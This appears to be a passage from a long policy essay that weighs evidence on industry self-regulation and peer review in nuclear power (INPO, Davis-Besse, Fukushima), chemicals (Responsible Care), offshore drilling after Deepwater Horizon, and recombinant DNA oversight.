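World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the oil spill commission in 2010. A typical American reactor's annual output rose from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at a typical plant, and workers' exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. These gains have largely lasted, although INPO reports that shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years.

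These numbers measure reliability more directly than safety. An emergency shutdown stresses equipment and shows that something went wrong, so fewer are better. Each one also costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so a plant that went from seven a year to none would save about $70 million a year. Owners therefore have a strong reason to prevent shutdowns even if they don't care about public safety. A sea wall against a flood that may never come brings in no extra revenue, and these figures would not show that it was missing.

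The lack of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years of American operation before the accident, and there have been roughly 4,500 since. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance that a single meltdown would fall within the first 400 of those 4,900 reactor-years would be about 8%. The risk probably did fall, but the record alone does not establish that it fell or who was responsible.

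People often cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that INPO caused the improvement. The research is a master's thesis, Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer model of how information passes between INPO and the industry, and connected it to an existing model of a utility. In the simulation, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This shows that sharing lessons could plausibly have such an effect, but the result depends largely on the model's assumptions about how plants learn. Khan did not compare real plants with and without INPO, which was impossible in the United States because every utility had joined.

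At least three other things could explain the improvement.

The first alternative explanation is stricter regulation. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC held utilities to tougher operating standards after the 1979 accident, until the industry complained that detailed requirements were distracting it from more important safety problems. The NRC also stationed inspectors at plants, graded them and kept a watch list of the worst. Operating data show that utilities ran their reactors after the accident as if careless operation had become much more expensive. But INPO began its work at the same time as the NRC became stricter, so either could have raised that cost.

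Experience may also explain the improvement. With almost no new plants on order, the same companies ran the same reactors for decades and would have improved anyway. But INPO was responsible for part of this learning, because it helped plants learn from each other's mistakes as well as their own. When something goes wrong at one plant, INPO can send every other plant a report with mandatory recommendations, and its evaluators later check whether the plants followed them.

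Finally, several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. A utility that had been able to pass its costs on to customers now lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. In a speech to utility managers, the NRC (2000) credited "competitive market forces" with dramatic improvements in how companies ran their plants.

The timing suggests that competition explains the gains in output better than it explains the gains in safety. Significant events, meaning incidents serious enough for the NRC to count separately, fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997, before competition had reached most of the industry. Output improved more slowly at some companies. Commonwealth Edison's reactors produced about half of their maximum in 1997, 18 years after INPO's founding, and gained more than 15 percentage points the following year. These late gains have more than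 one possible cause, because the NRC was replacing its system of oversight in the same period, as NRC historian Wellock recounts in *Near Death*.

INPO therefore probably helped, most clearly by spreading lessons between plants, but the available evidence is not enough to determine by how much. The evidence for combining INPO and the NRC is stronger than the evidence for either one alone.

### Davis-Besse

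In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the steel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was four inches by five and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water.

NRC investigators concluded that there had been signs of the corrosion since at least 1998. INPO evaluated each plant about every two years, so its teams had probably visited while the hole was growing. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion. It blamed the failure on oversight that did not produce accurate information about the plant's condition. The NRC had even let the owner postpone an inspection for cracked tubes that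 required shutting down the plant.

Boric acid was a known hazard. The NRC required plants to have a programme to control it, and the industry had seen two similar cases in 1987. Davis-Besse's owner did not properly remove the deposits on the lid or recognise what they meant. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force judged the damage preventable and faulted the regulator, the owner and the industry for not following up earlier experience.

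Davis-Besse shows why inspectors and peer reviewers may miss the same hazards. Both depended on the owner to clean the reactor lid, look underneath and report what was there, and a second overseer adds little when it relies on the same source of information as the first.

INPO later concluded in a confidential report that the owner had put production ahead of safety, and it warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The public saw this warning only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and the NRC's managers accepted 49 of their task force's 51 recommendations.

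The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, credits the NRC with restoring a good safety culture at several troubled plants. It also argues that the NRC's own staff may be as reluctant to raise problems as workers at those plants had been. The group has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the utilities pay for it.

### Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extends peer review to reactors around the world. Operators set it up in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and INPO runs one of its four regional centres. WANO's members included the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in March 2011 after a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off power to its cooling systems.

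WANO's reviews at the time mainly concerned how people ran a plant, including maintenance, training and the conduct of operators. The height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators were design decisions that operators and national regulators had made long before. A WANO team could therefore have found the control room excellent without addressing the plant's exposure to the sea. The Japanese regulator, which had responsibility for the design, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

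Before the Fukushima accident, peer reviewers were not asked to examine the risks from earthquakes and tsunamis, so better reviewers would not have closed this gap. Closing it would have required experts on those hazards from outside plant operations. After the accident, WANO widened its reviews to include emergency preparedness and some design issues. In 2024, INPO issued a standard on resilience to external events such as extreme weather.

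WANO also lacks much of what makes INPO effective. Its members work under different governments, and many do not share an insurer. In an article summarised in *Experts call for strong regulation and peer review* (2012), Sidney Drell, George Shultz and Steven Andreasen urged WANO to strengthen its reviews and suggested fines would help. They wanted every country with nuclear power to have both peer review and an independent regulator, and warned that industry could capture the American regulator too, since it pays much of the regulator's budget.

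### Downer's argument about reactor safety

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that even an honest and thorough review of the calculations regulators use to approve a reactor design may be unable to establish that the reactor is safe enough. In these calculations, engineers list the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the results. The French manufacturer Areva told British regulators that one of its reactors would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years.

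Downer and Ramana ask why anyone should believe such a number. People trust engineers partly because their methods look rigorous, but every test and model depends on judgements about how well it represents the real machine. Experience is a better reason for trust. Bridges mostly stay up, and when one falls, engineers learn which judgement was wrong. Engineers cannot check reactors this way. To be 95% confident that catastrophes happen less than once in a million reactor-years, they would have to observe about three million reactor-years without one. With 400 reactors running, that would take 7,500 years.

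Serious accidents have happened far more often than the official calculations implied, and Downer and Ramana criticize governments for treating Chernobyl and Fukushima as exceptions with little relevance to other reactors. One reply is that designs and operators differ, so an accident in the Soviet Union may reveal little about the risk at a plant in Ohio. But dividing reactors into smaller groups leaves even less experience from which to judge each group.

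The argument is much stronger against the estimate of total risk than against comparisons. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, and replacing an unreliable pump lowers the risk whatever the total is. INPO's grades are comparisons of this kind. Its evaluators can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but not whether the best plants, those with a grade of 1, are safe enough to stand near a city. The NRC has to decide that when it grants a licence, and it has no more data on meltdowns than INPO does.

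### New companies and fewer inspections in 2026

INPO developed around a small group of utilities with large reactors of similar design. Its newest problem is start-ups, many from Silicon Valley, that want to build small reactors of new types. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

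Another of the nine, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. A former NRC official said that newcomers question any cost that does not help them make money, and that they have not yet seen INPO make a plant more reliable.

The one-in-nine figure overstates the refusal, because the programme had 11 suppliers in all, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, and many start-ups were years from selling electricity. But the technology is moving quickly. Five reactor designs started a sustained chain reaction between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

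Rees's explanation gives reasons to worry about companies that stay outside peer review. An accident at a start-up's reactor could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so the established utilities have as much to lose as before. The start-up itself has less to lose, because it may own one reactor and no older plants, and bankruptcy would limit what it paid. New designs are also the most likely to have novel hazards, and reviewers with experience of the technology are hardest to find for them.

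Meanwhile the NRC is doing less routine inspection. The changes it voted for in March 2026, together with others made in 2025 or proposed for security inspections, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance, better technology, and instructions from Congress and the president. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has also defended the reduction by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

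The recent record partly supports him. In the NRC's ratings for 2025, five reactors were in the second-highest of five categories and none was lower. The cuts apply to existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, so they do not yet leave any start-up without either kind of oversight.

But some of the cuts affect the inspections most relevant to a case like Davis-Besse. The staff had proposed reducing engineering inspections from 280 to 175 hours a year at each plant. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners approved the new inspection, but only once every three years. If each one still takes 175 hours, the average falls to about 58 hours a year. The team that checks how plants find and fix their own problems will also come every three years, with two members instead of four, according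 to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*.

The NRC's commissioners told staff in written instructions that they could increase inspections again after a significant decline in safety (NRC, 2026). That depends on noticing the decline, which took about four years at Davis-Besse. The NRC could compensate by checking INPO's work more closely, which is the kind of light oversight that van Koten's experiments favour. Its agreement with INPO already lets NRC staff watch some evaluations, but only if the plant's owner consents.

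Insurers may bring the new companies into INPO before the NRC does, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. That pressure will be weak until a company has a commercial plant to insure, and by then it will have made most of its design decisions.

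## The record of voluntary programmes in chemicals and offshore drilling

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Like the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, the industry responded by promising to regulate itself. But its programme, Responsible Care, had little of what made INPO effective.

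### How Responsible Care worked

The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what firms had to do without specifying the results they had to achieve. One of them required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) says a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

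Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the firm had to check. The association could expel members that ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings where executives from leading firms pressured the others.

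King and Lenox suspected that a voluntary programme could help careless firms hide. If careful and careless firms both belong, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, and a careless firm can share the careful firms' reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

### Pollution at member plants

To test this, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

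Firms that joined were on average dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox found the slower improvement when they compared members with non-members. When they compared each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. This second test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

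The main difficulty in judging a voluntary programme is that firms choose whether to join. A firm might join because it finds pollution unusually hard to cut, and its poor record would then have nothing to do with the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. If Dow Chemical joined because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana.

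With this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by nearly four years. The method assumes that a firm's efforts at one plant do not make it cheaper to cut pollution at its others. This is a strong assumption, since companies often copy what works from one site to another.

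The size of the effect also varied with the data and method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee and mostly found no difference between members and non-members, although some calculations gave an increase of 7% to 9%. Neither research team found that membership reduced pollution on average. The claim that membership made pollution worse is plausible but much less certain.

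### Accidents at member plants

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

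That figure is probably too high. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports raw data in which member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a statistical model that puts the members' rate without the programme at 4.31, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. Members did tend to run larger and more hazardous plants, but a gap that wide is hard to believe. The result also rests on only 304 accidents and is significant at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant.

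When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, which would be roughly 30%. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences between plants. They calculate that even with this smaller effect, the programme avoided losses of $180 million a year.

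If membership did reduce accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that firms gained more from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant and raises its insurance costs, so preventing one at least partly pays for itself. Managers can also do much of the work by being more attentive, and workers have a strong reason to help because they would be the first to be hurt. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the study were not regulated at the time, so a firm that cut its releases might save nothing. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a report and discuss safety with their peers, which may have been enough to get them to do what was already in their firms' interest.

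The shared reputation that had brought the firms together gave them less reason to improve their plants or police one another. As King and Lenox point out, fishermen who share a fishery can protect it only by catching fewer fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without changing their plants. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. This reduction in harm benefited the members, but because each had less to lose from another firm's carelessness, each also had less reason to police the others.

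### Outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, slowly added outside checks. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes a voluntary peer review that began in 1996. The review confirmed that a firm had management systems in place but did not examine its emissions or breaches of the law. In 2002 the Council announced that it would require certification by independent auditors. The scheme started in 2005, and every member had to pass audits of its headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, then renew its certificate every three years.

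On a Tuck School of Business page, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". Later evidence does not support this optimism. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from members and non-members before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants, and found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the accident study could have missed a modest benefit, but this is less of a problem for emissions, which plants report every year.

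One explanation is that the auditors checked whether a firm had procedures for setting and reviewing goals, not whether its plants released less pollution. The auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. Another explanation is that certification had little left to add. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original requirements, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

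### The offshore regulator and its source of rules

Offshore drilling companies had no inspection body of their own when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011 and blamed both the companies and the government.

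The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased out the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. The government wanted the money and companies wanted quick permits, so over the years the agency came under pressure to put production ahead of safety. It also had too few technical experts to keep up with drilling in ever deeper water.

MMS made up for this shortage by turning standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, into federal regulations. API had expertise, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed rules that would raise costs. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards no longer reflected best practice and had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that MMS's reliance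 on these standards weakened the whole federal regulatory system.

The gaps in the rules concerned hazards that drillers knew well. Cement seals a well against the oil and gas around it, yet there were no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement. The cement mixture that the contractor Halliburton prepared for Macondo had repeatedly failed tests in Halliburton's own laboratory. There were also no rules for the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. Operators in the Gulf had reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, so writing such rules did not require anticipating a new hazard.

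MMS had also tried to make each operator adopt a safety and environmental management system, a written plan for finding and controlling its own hazards. It first proposed this in 1991, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*. API argued for voluntary practices instead, and the rule did not appear until after the blowout. By then Britain had required something similar for almost two decades, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Many of the companies that resisted the rule in the Gulf already worked under such systems in the North Sea.

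From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters than in European waters. Yet the United States had the lowest reported injury rate among comparable countries, which suggests that companies did not report many injuries. A regulator or peer reviewer who relied on those injury figures would have thought the Gulf was unusually safe.

Private reviews had not filled the gap. A few weeks before the explosion, reviewers working for Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, judged the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, though 46% of the crew members they surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger. BP already had an independent expert monitoring its safety reforms because an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, but the expert monitored only its American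 refineries.

### Whether the nuclear model suited offshore drilling

The commission recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute modeled on INPO, in addition to stronger federal regulation. It warned against self-regulation alone, using coal ash as an example. When political opposition blocked federal rules on this toxic waste, electric utilities offered a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, so good peer review in one part of a company evidently does not guarantee it in another.

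Oil companies had some of the same reasons to cooperate as the nuclear utilities. After the blowout, the government stopped all deepwater drilling, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, and according to early reports, insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50%. The companies could easily afford an institute, and they had more expertise than any government was likely to be able to hire.

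But the commission saw several reasons why the model might transfer badly:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Drilling rigs move between wells with different geology, and their technology keeps changing.
- The oil industry is more fragmented, with global companies, small independents and specialist contractors all working on the same wells.
- Visiting inspectors from a rival might learn trade secrets.
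- Executives feared that joint safety standards would expose them to antitrust claims.

Fragmentation is the least convincing of these objections, because the nuclear utilities had also worked in isolation before 1979. The number of sites is also manageable, since there were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites and an institute could start with the riskiest ones. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. INPO developed among utilities that regulation largely shielded from competition, whereas oil companies compete for leases and have more to keep secret from one another.

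Insurance would also have put less pressure on oil companies. The largest can cover their own losses, so they can ignore insurers. Smaller ones cannot, but the law capped their liability for most spill damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million unless they had been grossly negligent or broken a regulation. Congress considered raising the cap but hesitated because small operators said they could not afford the resulting premiums.

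Because the government owns the seabed, it had leverage over drilling operators that it lacked over chemical companies. The commission proposed that every new lease require the operator to join the institute or accept expert audits. It also called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" and insisted that the institute be independent of it.

### What the industry and government built

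National Geographic (2011) reported API's reply that it was already developing a deepwater safety programme based on the best practices of the nuclear and chemical industries. In 2011 API founded the Center for Offshore Safety and kept it inside its own organisation, against the commission's advice. The center collects data on incidents, shares lessons and supports audits of its members' safety systems. No federal rule requires an operator to join, so expulsion would harm a company far less than leaving INPO would harm a utility.

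In the autumn of 2010, the government made safety management systems compulsory, adopting a text that API had published as a voluntary recommendation in 1993. A 2013 revision required accredited outside auditors to check the systems. Companies therefore cannot opt out of being audited, which is an improvement on the early Responsible Care. However, the Center for Offshore Safety, which is part of the companies' own trade association, accredits the auditors. Operators also choose and pay their auditors, much as plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

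There is little evidence on whether any of this has made drilling safer. At the old rate of 79 losses of well control in 14 years, there would be about 56 in a decade, so a fall by half would be noticeable but hard to attribute to any one change. The safety rule applied to all operators at once, which leaves no comparison group, and it came at the same time as new rules on well design and a new regulator. Comparing the center's members with other operators would have the same problem as the studies of Responsible Care, because companies choose whether to join.

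The Department of the Interior also broke up MMS and gave safety to a separate Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, so that engineers and inspectors would have "greater independence, more budgetary autonomy, and clearer mission focus", according to the department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*. The bureau still answers to the same secretary as the office that sells the leases. The Trump administration has since moved to recombine the agencies, according to E&E News' *'Exceedingly reckless': Deepwater Horizon vets slam Trump offshore overhaul*. A merger would restore the regulator's conflict between revenue and safety. That conflict matters more offshore than in nuclear power because the offshore industry's own safety body is still part of its lobby.

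## The record of review committees in genetic engineering

Molecular biologists set up controls on genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone, and without knowing whether it ever would, whereas nuclear utilities, chemical firms and offshore drillers all reformed after a major accident.

### From a pause to guidelines

Recombinant DNA, a technique first reported in 1972, lets researchers move genes from one species into the cells of another, usually a bacterium. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would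 join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most work to resume if containment matched the estimated risk. It deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and recommended starting with the strictest protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved.

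The 1974 letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to form an advisory committee. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by Talbot, an NIH official. The guidelines NIH issued in mid-1976 were stricter than the conference had proposed, according to the summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

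The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. For the higher levels, researchers altered *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients rarely found in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to give NIH data on how well it survived. The guidelines also banned some experiments outright.

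A researcher looked up the containment levels required for the planned experiment and, for many types of work, applied to the biosafety committee at their university. Some experiments also needed approval from NIH. The system combined rules written by practitioners with peer review of individual cases. The Asilomar statement had warned that no classification could anticipate every situation and made each investigator responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more protection than the guidelines suggested.

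### How the guidelines changed

In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH took another 18 months to issue the first revision of its guidelines. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, blames the delay on the lack of a revision procedure in the 1976 guidelines, which meant that a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. He gives this explanation in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time.

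The December 1978 version added a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated and voted in public, and an NIH official made the final decision. From then on, the guidelines changed about every three months. In January 1980, for example, NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, a strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

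NIH could move this fast partly because the guidelines were conditions on its grants, and it could change them without Congress. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks, although Fredrickson thought the early restrictions had made the risks harder to study. Kaplow's warning about the cost of rewriting rules for a changing technology mattered less here, because so many laboratories used the same strain that one revision could cover much of the field.

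Nearly all the major revisions loosened the guidelines. Researchers wanted looser rules, so they had a strong reason to gather the evidence and propose the changes. The same procedure might have worked much more slowly if new evidence had supported tighter rules.

### Gaps and uneven committees

The guidelines bound institutions that received federal money for this research. From 1980, companies could submit their work to NIH, and many did, but no national law required it. A few states and cities made the guidelines compulsory.

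The local committees could judge only what researchers brought to them. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH investigated only after he had treated the patients. It then restricted his grants, and the penalties affected his ability to win new ones for three years.

Each institution also chose most of its own reviewers, who might be the applicant's colleagues. From 1978, every committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their recent minutes. Many did not supply usable records, and some were not meeting. The survey is better evidence of uneven record-keeping than of uneven judgement,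 because a committee that refused to share minutes with campaigners may still have reviewed experiments well. To compare the committees' judgement properly, researchers would have to give the same proposals to many of them, much as the NeurIPS organisers did with papers.

Outsiders can now check on review committees more easily. Since June 2025, NIH has published the names of every registered committee's members, and it expects institutions to post the committees' meeting minutes, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes.

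### The Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program relies on administrative rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, have its staff screened by the FBI, admit inspectors, and report any theft, loss or release. Congress greatly strengthened these rules after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001.

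| | NIH guidelines and local committees | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Institutions with NIH support | Any laboratory in the country |
| What triggers oversight | Altering or synthesising genetic material | Holding, using or moving a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Who judges | Mostly colleagues at the institution | Government inspectors |
| Main sanction | Loss of funding | Fines, suspension or prosecution |
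| Main gap | Pathogens that nobody has modified | Organisms that are not on the list |

The program produces better data on incidents because reporting is a legal duty. Between 2004 and 2010 the CDC received 727 reports of possible thefts, losses and releases, and it identified 11 infections among laboratory workers. These numbers depend on laboratories reporting honestly. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not report it until the following year, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents and the university paid a $1 million penalty, whereas a local biosafety committee could not have imposed comparable sanctions.

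Inspectors also cannot check what nobody has declared. In July 2014, staff clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox virus that had been there for decades. A year later the US Army learned that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had been sending out live anthrax spores for more than ten years. The laboratory was registered, but it had treated the spores with radiation and shipped them as harmless, believing them dead. Anthrax was about the best-known hazard on the list, but the novel problem was that the treatment did not always kill it. The government later added requirements for proving that such treatments work.

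### What the lack of accidents shows

By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant organisms in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an actual hazard. This does not prove that the committees prevented accidents, because the experiments may have been harmless. Suppose the experiments would have caused ten accidents in a decade without controls, and the controls prevented 95% of them. The expected number of accidents is then 0.5, and if accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none is about 61%, compared with 100% if the experiments were harmless. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

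The loosening of the guidelines is a better test. NIH relaxed containment for much of the field between 1978 and the early 1980s, and no wave of accidents followed. If the weaker controls had prevented only half of the ten accidents, the expected number would be five, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. It is therefore more likely that the typical experiment was safe to begin with. Walters also concludes, with hindsight, that the research posed no unique dangers. But the test doesn't cover the most hazardous experiments, which stayed under tighter control, and it would miss an infection that nobody traced to a laboratory.

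### Two readings of Asilomar

Walters considers Asilomar prudent. Nobody in 1975 could estimate the risk, and he thinks the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. He also argues that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves.

On the sceptical reading, the Asilomar organisers wanted to keep outsiders from deciding. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The organisers invited few people from outside the field, and the conference statement covers only biological hazards and their containment. It does not discuss deliberate misuse, which states were addressing separately through the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological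 sciences*). The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it also funded (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). By 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the guidelines voluntary.

The two readings are compatible, since people can take a danger seriously and also prefer to manage it themselves. *Pathogen Security*, a paper sympathetic to self-government, lists avoiding restrictive legislation as one benefit of acting early. The threat of a law probably made the rules stricter than scientists would otherwise have accepted, as DeMarzo and colleagues' model would predict.

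Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that outsiders had to be kept away. In 1976 the city council stopped all work at the P3 and P4 levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. This result also counts against the harshest sceptical reading, because a board with no stake in the research found the scientists' rules nearly good enough. NIH also brought more outsiders onto its own advisory committee, which began with 14 scientists. From the end of 1978, at least six of its 25 members had to be experts in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

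### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Research meant to give a pathogen new abilities does not fit the old assumption that most experiments are safe. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" work say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics fear an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

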